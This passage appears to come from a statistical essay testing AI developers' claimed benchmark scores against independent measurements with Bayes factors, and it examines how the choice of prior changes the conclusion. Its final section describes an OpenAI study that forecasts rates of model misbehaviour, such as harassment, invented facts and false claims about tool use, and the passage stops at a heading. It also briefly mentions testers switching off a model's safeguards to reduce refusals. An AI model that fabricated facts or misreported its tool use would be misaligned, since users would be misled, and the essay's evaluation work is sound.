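| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.59 | 2.19 | 2.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 1.86 |
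| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 0.32 | 1.40 | 2.05 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 2.62 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.54 | 1.87 | 2.17 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.88 | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | 0.32 | 1.43 | 2.10 |

*Scores, standard errors and p-values from Epoch AI. The Bayes factors use the formula above.*

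All eight results favour the claims only weakly. Jeffreys would have called each "not worth more than a bare mention". Starting from even odds, the probability of GPT-5's claim rises to 69% and that of Llama 4 Maverick's to 58%.

The evidence is weak because the standard errors limit how large the Bayes factor can be. The factor reaches its maximum, $\sqrt{1+\tau^2/s^2}$, when the measured score equals the claim exactly and the exponential is 1. The last column shows this maximum, which is below 3 for every claim. DeepSeek R1 has the highest p-value of the eight because its claimed and measured scores nearly coincide, but its Bayes factor is lower than those of GPT-5 and Grok 4, whose scores Epoch AI measured more precisely.

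Evidence against a claim has no such limit. With GPT-5's standard error, a gap of more than 3.2 points would count against the claim, and a gap of 6.1 points would count against it by 10 to 1. A gap of 4.3 points would have a p-value of 0.05, but would count against the claim by only 2 to 1.

Miller recommends working out what an evaluation could detect before running it. If GPT-5's true score were 5 points below the claim, this test would favour the alternative about 79% of the time, but would reach 10 to 1 only about 31% of the time. Even if the scores matched exactly, a correct claim would reach a factor of 10 only if the standard error fell to about 0.5 points. At 85% accuracy, that would take about 5,000 independent questions, about 25 times as many as GPQA Diamond contains.

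### Multiplying the eight factors

The eight Bayes factors in the table multiply to about 140, which is "decisive" on Jeffreys' scale. With even prior odds, that would give a posterior probability of 99.3%.

That probability is easy to misread because the product compares only two hypotheses, that all eight claims are exactly right and that all eight are wrong, each by its own independent amount. It leaves out mixtures, such as six right and two wrong. If each claim separately starts with a 50% chance of being right, the eight results raise the probability that all eight claims are right from 0.4% to only 3%, and the expected number of correct claims from 4 to 5.2.

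Adding one model can also change the product a lot. Epoch AI's eight models don't include the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic claimed 65% and Epoch AI measured 55% with a standard error of 3 points. The formula gives odds of about 31 to 1 against that claim. Including this model would cut the product from 140 to about 4.5. Epoch AI left it out because it uses only each developer's best model, not because of the result, but a reader who sees only the product can't tell how much it depends on that rule.

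The multiplication also requires the errors to be independent. Epoch AI tests models with consistent settings, including an empty system prompt, so a setting that doesn't suit current models could lower all eight measurements together. If this shared error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the product would fall from 140 to about 100.

A shared error in the claims would matter much more. For example, developers might all publish the best of several runs, which would inflate their scores by similar amounts. To allow for this, suppose that under the alternative all eight claims share one unknown offset, again with a standard deviation of 5 points. When each model is weighted by the precision of its measurement, the claims average 0.7 points above Epoch AI's scores, with a standard error of 0.9. The Bayes factor in favour of the claims is then 4.3 instead of 140. If Epoch AI's measurements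 might also share a 2-point error, the factor falls to 2.4, and the eight comparisons together would provide hardly more evidence than GPT-5's alone.

### The claim as a second measurement

The calculation so far has treated the developer's score as exact. A tester can instead treat it as another measurement and ask whether a single success rate explains both scores. GPT-5's claimed 85.7% is about 170 correct answers out of 198, and the measured 84.5% is about 167. The count of 167 is a simplification, because Epoch AI tests most models several times and averages the results.

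Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, describe the most popular Bayesian test for this problem. Under the hypothesis of equality, one unknown rate $\theta$ produced both counts, and every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. Under the alternative, each count has its own rate, and the two rates are independent and uniform. Each count from 0 to $n$ then has a probability of $1/(n+1)$. For counts of $a$ and $b$, the Bayes factor is

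$$B=\frac{\displaystyle\int_0^1\binom{n}{a}\binom{n}{b}\theta^{a+b}(1-\theta)^{2n-a-b}\,d\theta}{1/(n+1)^2}=\frac{(n+1)^2}{2n+1}\cdot\frac{\binom{n}{a}\binom{n}{b}}{\binom{2n}{a+b}}.$$

With $n=198$, $a=170$ and $b=167$, this is $99.75\times0.103$, or about 10. The same two scores gave a factor of 2.2 in the earlier test.

The difference is easiest to explain by predicting one score from the other. If a single rate produced both counts, then given the developer's 170, the probability that a tester gets exactly 167 correct answers is 5.1%. With separate rates, the developer's 170 provides no information about the tester's result, so a score of 167 has the same probability as a score of 20, which is 1 in 199, or 0.5%. Dividing 5.1% by 0.5% gives 10.

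Nobody who doubts OpenAI's 85.7% thinks the true score is as likely to be 10% as 80%. Two independent uniform rates differ by 33 points on average, compared with 4 points under the bell-curve alternative. The claim does better against the uniform alternative because that alternative is vaguer, just as the fair coin did well against "this coin is biased".

Treating the claim as a noisy measurement weakens the evidence. If the tester keeps the 5-point bell curve but includes binomial noise in both scores, the standard error of the gap is 3.6 points and the Bayes factor is 1.6. The rise from 1.6 to 10 comes entirely from replacing the bell curve with uniform rates.

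The uniform version also becomes more generous as scores approach 0% or 100%. Two identical scores on 198 questions give these factors:

| Both scores | Correct answers | Bayes factor for a common rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 and 99 | 8 |
| 96% | 190 and 190 | 20 |
| 100% | 198 and 198 | 100 |

A common rate near 100% predicts the next score very precisely, while separate rates still allow any score. Dablander and colleagues show how large the effect can be with a trial of blood-pressure treatment in pregnancy, in which 15 of 493 women in one group and 13 of 488 in the other lost the pregnancy. The uniform test favours equal rates by 12.3 to 1, but a test with a prior that expects small differences between rare events favours them by only 1.2 to 1. The same problem affects tests of the best current models, which get almost every GPQA Diamond question right.

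### Standard errors that look too wide

The eight z-values suggest that the standard errors don't suit this comparison. If the claims are right and the errors are independent and the correct size, each squared z-value should average 1, so the eight squares should add up to about 8. They add up to 3.0, and a total that low would occur by chance only about 7% of the time.

Noise in the developers' own scores makes this more surprising, because it should push the two sets of scores further apart. If each claim came from a separate set of questions and had as much noise as Epoch AI's measurement, a total of 3.0 or less would occur less than 1% of the time.

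The likely explanation is that Epoch AI's standard errors, which follow Miller's method, include question-sampling error. That error largely cancels here because the developers used the same questions.

The published figures allow a rough correction. One run of GPT-5 at 84.5% accuracy would have a binomial variance of 6.61, in squared percentage points. Epoch AI's standard error of 2.2 corresponds to a variance of 4.84. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and averaging 16 runs removes 15/16 of the run noise. The variance of the run noise in a single run is therefore about

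$$(6.61-4.84)\times\frac{16}{15}\approx1.9,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If OpenAI ran the test once, the gap between its score and Epoch AI's 16-run average should also have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, instead of 2.2.

The same correction works for Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large. The other three models have standard errors about as large as a single run would produce, so we can't separate out the run noise from their published figures. For the five models, correcting the errors raises the sum of the squared z-values from 2.4 to 4.2, much closer to the expected 5.

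| Model | Published standard error | Estimated error of the gap | Original Bayes factor | Corrected Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Estimates assume 16 runs by Epoch AI and one run behind each claim.*

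These are reconstructions from rounded numbers, and the number of runs behind each claim is a guess. A low total for eight models could also be luck, but the correction brings the total roughly to its expected value without assuming anything special about the developers. It strengthens the evidence for claims that closely match the measurement and weakens it for Llama 4 Maverick, whose 2.8-point gap is harder to explain as noise, though none of the five factors reaches 4.

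Smaller errors also make stronger evidence easier to get. With run noise of 1.4 points, about 15 runs each by the developer and the tester would reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.5 points, enough for a Bayes factor of 10 if the averages matched. Doing those runs is far easier than writing 5,000 questions. If the developer also published its score on every question, the tester could calculate the standard error directly from the differences on each question, as Miller recommends for comparing two models.

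### Claims from 2026

This test can rarely be run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected results for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that 98.2% of them had scores from only one party. For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic information needed to repeat the evaluation, and the outsiders' entries contained 17% of it on average.

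OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has both a claimed and a measured score on GPQA Diamond. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's claimed score as 93.6%. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, measured 95.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The measured score is higher than the claimed one, possibly because CAISI switched off some of the model's safeguards to reduce refusals.

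The formula gives a Bayes factor of 1.7 in favour of the claim. But 10% of a bell curve centred on 93.6% with a standard deviation of 5 points lies above 100%, where scores are impossible. Cutting the curve off at 100% and rescaling it reduces the factor to 1.5. For the eight older models, this correction would have made almost no difference.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* provides independent scores for many more models. It doesn't list standard errors, so the table uses the binomial formula for a single run on 198 questions.

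| Model | Tester | Claimed | Measured | Standard error | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | 93.6 | 95.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Vals AI | 93.6 | 93.18 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Vals AI | 94.3 | 95.45 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Vals AI | 94.2 | 90.15 | 2.1 | 0.48 |

*Claims as listed by There's An AI For That. The Bayes factors use the 5-point alternative, cut off at 100%.*

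The result for Claude Opus 4.7 counts against the claim by about 2 to 1, as weak as the evidence for the others. A different tester might also have got a different result. For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI measured 91.4% using the developer's recommended settings and says it reproduced the company's own score. Vals AI measured 85.61% for the same model, a larger gap than any among Epoch AI's eight.

The bell-curve formula fails when a model answers every question correctly. CAISI reports a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 for GPT-5.5 on 30 mathematics problems. If OpenAI had claimed 100%, the standard error of zero would have made the Bayes factor infinite. The common-rate test gives a finite factor of 16 for two perfect scores on 30 questions, though the uniform priors make even this too high.

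Agreement on GPQA Diamond is also little evidence for a developer's other claims. In a separate evaluation, CAISI (2026) reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that DeepSeek had reported for V4 Pro. DeepSeek's full set of results suggested that the model was about as capable as rivals released two months earlier. But CAISI's set of benchmarks, which was chosen in advance and included private tests, put the model level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

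A much larger comparison, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) by Sam Donahue, matched 194 scores claimed by developers with independent ones. The claimed scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. If the pairs were statistically independent, that interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 points for individual gaps, so the 5-point alternative may be too narrow as well as wrongly centred.

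The matching of model and benchmark names across sources is a weak point of the study. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model did the matching, and that an audit found 27 problems with the method, including arbitrary rules for outliers. The page also presents a GPQA Diamond pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average bias, although the average is 25 times that gap.

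Epoch AI's eight comparisons can test whether reported GPQA Diamond scores are inflated by 5 points. If the errors are independent, the Bayes factor is about 60,000 in favour of no inflation over a shared inflation of exactly 5 points. It falls to about 7 if Epoch AI's measurements might share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

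## How the answer depends on the prior

The Bayes factor of 2.2 in favour of OpenAI's GPQA Diamond score for GPT-5 depends on the alternative it was tested against, a bell curve centred on the claim with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 5 points. The 5 points were a guess, and another tester might reasonably have chosen 1 or 20.

### One measurement, five answers

The table keeps Epoch AI's data fixed, with 85.7% claimed and 84.5% measured with a standard error of 2.2 points. Only the alternative changes.

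| Alternative for the true score | Probability it gives to a measurement near 84.5%, per point | Bayes factor for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, $\tau$ = 1 point | 14.6% | 1.1 |
| Bell curve, $\tau$ = 5 points | 7.1% | 2.2 |
| Bell curve, $\tau$ = 10 points | 3.9% | 4.0 |
| Bell curve, $\tau$ = 20 points | 2.0% | 7.9 |
| Any score from 0 to 100, equally likely | 1.0% | 15.6 |

On Jeffreys' scale, the evidence goes from "not worth more than a bare mention" to "strong", although nobody has asked GPT-5 another question.

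The claim gives a measurement near 84.5% a probability of 15.6% per point in every row. The Bayes factor rises only because the alternatives get worse. The uniform one puts 80% of its probability on true scores below 80%, which hardly anyone would expect of GPT-5, so it has little left for the scores that might plausibly occur. A vague alternative therefore helps the claim. (The 20-point bell curve also puts 24% of its probability on impossible scores above 100%. Cutting that part off lowers its Bayes factor from 7.9 to 6.0.)

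An estimate of the true score depends much less on the prior than the Bayes factor does. If the claim is wrong, the 20-point alternative and the uniform one both give an estimate of 84.5 ± 2.2, yet the Bayes factor differs by a factor of two between them. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) attributes the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the fact that it always scores predictions made from the prior, before the data have updated it.

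An alternative can also be too narrow. Epoch AI's score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 points below Anthropic's claim, and the 5-point alternative gave odds of 31 to 1 against that claim. A 1-point alternative gives only 1.7 to 1, because a hypothesis that allows only small errors explains a 10-point gap only slightly better than the claim does. The odds against the claim peak at about 47 to 1 near $\tau$ = 10 and fall to 19 to 1 for the uniform alternative, so a very narrow alternative is more favorable to this claim than a vague one.

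### The prior odds are a separate matter

Statisticians use "prior" both for the probability of a hypothesis and for the distribution of parameter values under it. Only the distribution affects the Bayes factor. A reader who trusts OpenAI's claim and one who doubts it start from different odds, but if they agree on the alternative hypothesis, they multiply those odds by the same Bayes factor.

Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, notes that the Bayes factor's dependence on the prior distribution surprises people. Textbooks often introduce the Bayes factor as the number that updates the prior odds, which suggests that all the subjective judgement is in the odds.

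### More data and vaguer priors

When the alternative is much wider than the measurement error, the Bayes factor has a simple approximate form:

$$B\approx\frac{\tau}{s}\,e^{-z^2/2},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $z$ is the gap between claim and measurement in standard errors, $\sigma$ is the noise in one observation and $n$ is the number of observations. The p-value depends only on $z$. The Bayes factor also depends on $\tau/s$, which can increase while $z$ stays the same, either because $\tau$ is larger or because $s$ is smaller.

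One is to collect more data. With $z$ and $\tau$ fixed,

$$B\approx\frac{\tau\sqrt n}{\sigma}\,e^{-z^2/2}\;\to\;\infty\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

A result that just reaches p = 0.05 will therefore, in a large enough experiment, be strong evidence for the very hypothesis that the p-value rejects. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, illustrated it with telepathy experiments in which a guess had a one-in-five chance of being right. Suppose that, if telepathy exists, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A subject who succeeds in about 31% of 48 trials gets a p-value of 0.05 and a Bayes factor of about 1. A subject who succeeds in 20.6% of 16,000 trials gets the same p-value, but the data favour pure chance by about 18 to 1. (Lindley's text puts this second result at 1,600 trials, but his own table implies about ten times as many.)

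Jeffreys had described the effect in 1935, as *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) shows, and he thought it a sensible result. With 16,000 trials, a rate of 20.6% is still only two standard errors from chance, while nearly all the other rates that the telepathy hypothesis allowed now fit the data very poorly. The paper also quotes an argument by the statistician Jack Good that needs no prior. If a believer in telepathy names any specific rival rate, such as 27%, then with enough trials a success rate of 21% will differ significantly from 20%, even though it is far closer to 20% than to 27%.

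A benchmark can reach this region with a few thousand questions. Suppose a claim of 85.7% is treated as exact and the measured score falls short by two standard errors, which gives p = 0.046. Under the 5-point alternative, the evidence is 2.2 to 1 against the claim with 198 questions, where the shortfall is 5 points. It is neutral with about 2,400 questions, and it favours the claim by 6 to 1 with 100,000, where the shortfall is 0.2 points. Repeated runs on shared questions reach this region sooner, because the error from the choice of questions cancels out. If run noise is 1.4 points, as estimated for GPT-5, then with eight runs each by developer and tester, a statistically significant shortfall of 1.4 points is neutral evidence.

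The other way to increase $\tau/s$ is to make the alternative vaguer while the data stay the same. Maurice Bartlett pointed this out in 1957, after noticing that Lindley had left the width $I$ of the uniform prior out of his formula. With that width restored,

$$B=\frac{I}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}.$$

For GPT-5, $I$ is 100 and the formula gives the 15.6 in the table. If $I$ is infinite, any data give infinite support to the claim, which Bartlett called a "silly answer".

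Statisticians often treat the two effects as one. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) discusses them as two readings of the same paradox, while *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (Lovric, 2025) argues that only the effect of more data should be called the paradox. The distinction matters in practice because a careful choice of $\tau$ prevents the second effect but not the first.

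Bartlett suggested shrinking the prior as the sample grows, reasoning that people who plan large studies expect small effects. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the data could then never strongly support a true claim. For instance, if a tester always set $\tau$ to twice the standard error, even a perfect match could not give a Bayes factor above about 2.2, however many questions the model answered.

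### When the conclusion reverses

A different $\tau$ can change the direction of the evidence as well as its strength. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, works out exactly when. Write $k=\tau^2/s^2$. If the gap is larger than one standard error, there is a single flip point $k^*$, given by

$$(1+k^*)\ln(1+k^*)=z^2k^*.$$

If the measurement is more than one standard error from the claimed value, the same data can count against the claim when the alternative is narrow and in its favour when the alternative is wide. If the gap is one standard error or less, every bell curve centred on the claim gives a Bayes factor above 1, which favours the claim.

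None of Epoch AI's eight gaps exceeds one standard error, so no choice of $\tau$ can make any of those results evidence against the developer's claim. The choice of alternative does matter for Vals AI's result for Claude Opus 4.7, because the measured 90.15% is 1.9 standard errors below Anthropic's claim. The 5-point alternative gives about 2 to 1 against the claim, but the uniform alternative gives 3 to 1 in favour.

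There is a limit to how far a critic can push this. The alternative most damaging to a claim puts all its probability on the measured value, which gives

$$B_{\min}=e^{-z^2/2}.$$

Kass and Raftery describe this bound, and *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) builds a similar worst case for historical and political case studies. For GPT-5 the minimum is 0.86, so no alternative, whatever its shape, could make Epoch AI's measurement count against OpenAI's claim by more than 1.2 to 1. The worst case among the eight models is 1.6 to 1, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. For Claude Opus 4.7, the worst case is 6 to 1.

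The factor in favour of a claim has no comparable limit. It would be extremely large if the alternative were "GPT-5's true score is 0%", for example. Epoch AI's data therefore contain almost no evidence against the eight claims under any prior, but how strongly they support the claims depends on the prior chosen.

Several statisticians recommend publishing the whole curve of Bayes factors instead of one value. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) develops a version in which the horizontal axis is the size of the discrepancy between the hypotheses, so readers can look up the alternative they find plausible. For a single benchmark score the curve takes a moment to calculate, but a hierarchical model of many tasks might need hours of computing for each point. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, get the whole curve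 from one extra fit. They treat $\tau$ as unknown, make every value in some range equally likely, and fit the model once. With the claim in the numerator, the result is

$$B(\tau)=B(\tau_0)\,\frac{p(\tau_0\mid y)}{p(\tau\mid y)},$$

where $B(\tau_0)$ is a Bayes factor calculated in the ordinary way at one reference value, and $p(\tau\mid y)$ is the posterior density of $\tau$. A value of $\tau$ that the data make twice as plausible as the reference value halves the support for the claim.

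### Learning the alternative from past gaps

The reader still has to choose a point on the curve. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to testing hypotheses about language-processing systems, recommends a prior with a clear meaning or one learned from a small part of the data. For a benchmark claim, the obvious source of a prior is the record of earlier gaps between claimed and measured scores.

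A tester can use Epoch AI's other seven models to set an alternative for GPT-5. Their squared gaps average 3.0, but their squared standard errors average 7.7. The gaps are smaller than noise alone should produce, so they give no evidence of real errors in the claims, and the best estimate of $\tau$ is zero. The alternative is then identical to the claim, and the Bayes factor is exactly 1. A tester who ignored the noise and used the raw spread of 1.7 points would get a Bayes factor of 1.2.

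SPAR's larger comparison of 194 pairs of scores leads to a different answer. Claimed scores there were 5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of roughly 11. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) gives the formula for an alternative that is not centred on the claim. If $m$ is the average amount by which true scores differ from claimed ones, then

$$B=\sqrt{1+\frac{\tau^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\left[-\frac12\left\{\frac{(y-c)^2}{s^2}-\frac{(y-c-m)^2}{s^2+\tau^2}\right\}\right].$$

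With $m=-5$ and $\tau=11$, the Bayes factor for GPT-5 is 4.7. The Bayes factor can therefore range from 1 to 4.7, depending on whose past record the tester uses.

Both records also mix right and wrong claims. The alternative should describe how far off a claim is when it is wrong, but picking out the wrong claims already requires a test for them.

### Looking only for inflation

Developers gain from high scores, so a tester may want an alternative that covers only inflated claims. The simplest one keeps the lower half of the bell curve and doubles its height. For GPT-5 with $\tau$ = 5, about 69% of the two-sided alternative's posterior probability lies below the claim. Keeping only that side multiplies the alternative's marginal likelihood by $2\times0.69=1.38$, so the Bayes factor falls from 2.2 to 1.6.

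The change matters more for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. Llama's measured score was one standard error below the claim, and Mistral's was one standard error above it. Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.32 and a two-sided Bayes factor of 1.4. The one-sided alternative changes the factor to 0.87 for Llama and 3.8 for Mistral. Separating the two cases is an improvement, since a measured score above the claim is poor evidence of inflation.

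Analysts still need a basis for choosing the prior's width. For GPT-5, the one-sided Bayes factor is 0.9 with a prior standard deviation of 1 point and 5.6 with one of 20 points.

### Default priors

Many researchers use their software's default prior, and Dablander and colleagues show how much the result can depend on which default that is. They re-analysed 39 findings of no difference between two proportions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The popular test with independent uniform priors gave a median Bayes factor of 12.3 in favour of no difference. A second test, which puts its priors on log-odds, gave a median of 4.8. In a comparison of two vaccines against human papillomavirus, the first test gave factors of around 100, while the second never exceeded 10.

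Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 1% to 2% is as large as the step from 33% to 50%. The second test's alternative therefore allows for small absolute differences between two very low or very high proportions, while the first test's alternative mostly does not. Two perfect scores on 100 questions would give a Bayes factor of 51 in the first test and 1.4 in the second.

The uniform test gave a factor of 10 for GPT-5's two scores, while a bell-curve approximation to the log-odds test gives about 3.4. Dablander and colleagues want the log-odds test to become the default, and it is clearly better for benchmark scores. But its default standard deviation is 1 in log-odds, and a shift of that size would move a model from 85% to 68% or 94%, which is still a large error for a published score.

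*Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* examines four Bayes factors at their recommended default settings and finds that they are usually biased either for or against the hypothesis of no effect, in ways that users can't predict. Using a default removes the temptation to adjust the prior, but the default value has no particular connection with benchmark scores.

### Replication Bayes factors

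Psychologists who repeat each other's experiments must also choose a prior, and some base it on the original study. *Bayesian tests to quantify the result of a replication attempt* (2014) introduced a test that compares a sceptic's position, that there is no effect, with a proponent's, that the effect is about as large as the original study found, with the uncertainty that remained after that study. *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) shows that the published test statistics and sample sizes can be enough to calculate such a Bayes factor, which is useful to an outsider who has only a developer's summary.

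A single benchmark score fits this scheme badly, because it has no sensible "no effect" value. A sceptic could use 25%, the score GPT-5 would get by guessing among the four options, but a measured 84.5% rules out guessing even if the developer inflated the claim by 20 points.

The scheme fits better when a developer claims an improvement. Suppose a company reports that its new model beats the old one by 6 points, with a standard error of 2, and an outsider measures the gain with the same precision. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) gives a closed formula for this case. Turned round to put the claim in the numerator, it yields:

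| Gain measured by the outsider | Bayes factor for the claimed gain over no gain |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 64 |
| 4 points | 4.1 |
| 3 points | 1.2 |
| 0 points | 0.07 |

The company's own result supplied the prior, so nobody had to invent one. However, a measured gain of 4 points supports the company by 4 to 1, even though it is a third smaller than the company reported. The test measures the evidence that the new model is better, not whether the reported number is right.

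*The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) tests the new data against a sceptic's prior instead of "no effect". The prior is just sceptical enough that the original result would leave the sceptic unconvinced. If being convinced requires odds of 10 to 1, the sceptic's prior for the gain in this example is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. An exact repeat of the 6-point gain would then favour the company over the sceptic by only 6 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 over someone who denied any gain.

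### Suspiciousness

Cosmologists often need to know whether two sets of observations fit the same model of the universe. A common measure is the ratio

$$R=\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}=\frac{P(B\mid A)}{P(B)},$$

which is how much more probable dataset $B$ becomes once dataset $A$ is known. If $A$ is OpenAI's claim, taken as exact, and $B$ is Epoch AI's measurement, then with a uniform prior from 0 to 100 $R$ is 15.6. It is the same calculation as the last row of the first table, and it rises with the width of the prior in the same way.

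In *Quantifying tensions in cosmological parameters*, Handley and Lemos (2019) found that the choice of prior had affected a real result. The Dark Energy Survey, which maps how galaxies cluster and how gravity distorts their images, had used $R$ to report that its first year of data agreed with the Planck satellite's observations of the cosmic microwave background. Handley and Lemos showed that narrower priors brought $R$ below 1. Widening the prior can hide a disagreement but can't create one, so they propose treating two datasets as in tension if any physically reasonable prior makes $R$ much less than 1.

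They also define a statistic that removes the prior, called the suspiciousness $S$. It divides $R$ by an "information ratio" $I$, which measures how unlikely the two results were to match by luck, given the width of the prior:

$$\ln S=\ln R-\ln I.$$

Both $R$ and $I$ grow with the width of the prior, so the width cancels, provided the prior is wide enough not to distort the estimates. On this measure, Planck data disagreed strongly with direct measurements of the universe's expansion rate and moderately with the Dark Energy Survey, but agreed with a survey of galaxy spacing. *On the tension between DESI DR2 BAO and CMB* (2025) applies the same measure to newer data.

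For one quantity with bell-curve errors, the formula reduces to

$$\ln S=\tfrac12-\tfrac12z^2.$$

GPT-5's value of $\ln S$ is 0.35. Handley and Lemos convert $\ln S$ to a probability by comparing $1-2\ln S$ with a chi-squared distribution. But $1-2\ln S$ equals $z^2$, so the result is 0.59, the same p-value Epoch AI had already calculated.

For a single benchmark score, removing the prior also removes the reason for using a Bayes factor. *unimpeded* (2025), a collection of cosmological calculations, notes that without the prior, $R$ loses its direct interpretation as a probability. A measurement ten times as precise as Epoch AI's, with a gap of 0.12 points instead of 1.2, would have the same suspiciousness, but its Bayes factor with the 5-point alternative would be about 20 instead of 2.2. Suspiciousness is more useful in cosmology, where the datasets constrain several quantities at once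 and the errors often don't follow a bell curve.

### Whether the dependence is a fault

Bartoš and colleagues defend the dependence on the prior, arguing that a different prior is a different hypothesis, which poses a different question and should get a different answer. "Is the claim exact, or off by a point or so?" is harder to settle than "Is the claim exact, or could the score be anything at all?", so the same measurement can reasonably give a clearer answer to the second. *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* (2010) goes further and calls the sensitivity an attractive feature. It argues that a theory in psychology often specifies which parameter values are likely and which are forbidden, and that a measure unaffected by the prior would leave out that part of the theory.

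Sensitivity to the prior also keeps Bayes factors consistent. *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by advocates of the method, shows that a researcher gets the same Bayes factor from analysing all the data together as from analysing them in batches and updating the prior after each batch. The results match only because the prior affects every step.

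Lovric replies that two Bayesian analysts with the same data can reach opposite conclusions, which makes it hard to call the Bayes factor a summary of the evidence in the data. Two analysts who use the same test at least agree on the p-value. He also warns that an analyst can "prove" any exact hypothesis by making the alternative vague enough. This is a practical danger for published benchmark scores. Without any arithmetic error on either side, OpenAI could use the uniform alternative and report strong evidence for its claim, while a critic could use the 1-point alternative and report none.

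Data can show that some alternatives are bad choices. Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* points out that dividing one Bayes factor by another cancels out the claim, which leaves a direct comparison of the two alternatives. For GPT-5, the 5-point alternative predicted the measurement 7 times as well as the uniform one. Over all eight of Epoch AI's models, treated as independent, it did better by about 4 million to 1, so a developer who used the uniform alternative would be relying on a hypothesis already discredited by the record. But by the same comparison, the 1-point alternative did better than the 5-point one by nearly 100 to 1, and an alternative with no width would do better still. All eight claims look right, so they can't show how far off a wrong claim would tend to be.

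The defence from psychology is also much weaker here. A psychological theory can predict which parameter values to expect, but no theory predicts how far off a developer's score will be when it is wrong. The tester has to judge that, and for a result like Claude Opus 4.7's the judgement determines which side the evidence favours, so a tester who makes it after seeing the 90.15% is choosing the verdict.

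## When exact equality is the wrong hypothesis

Testing whether a claim is exactly right has a second problem, which a careful choice of prior does not remove. Hardly any forecast or score is exactly right, so a large enough sample will count against nearly all of them, including the useful ones. OpenAI has run a study large enough to show this, in which it forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then measured the rates in hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

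### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Safety tests often use deliberately difficult prompts, so their failure rates don't show how often ordinary users will encounter failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the rates in ordinary use with a method called Deployment Simulation. The method takes users' conversations with the current model, cuts each off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and false statements about using a tool. The forecast is the share of replies it flags. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

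OpenAI made both the forecasts and the measurements, so this is not an independent test, and a mistake by the grader could affect both in the same way. But the forecasts are specific numbers that the later measurements could contradict.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because the researchers ran the simulations of earlier models after those models had been in use.

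The researchers revised even the blind forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on March 5, estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not violate the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The new forecast for harassment was 36.5 per 100,000. The observed rate was 63.4, so in this case the revision made the forecast worse.

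### How good the forecasts were

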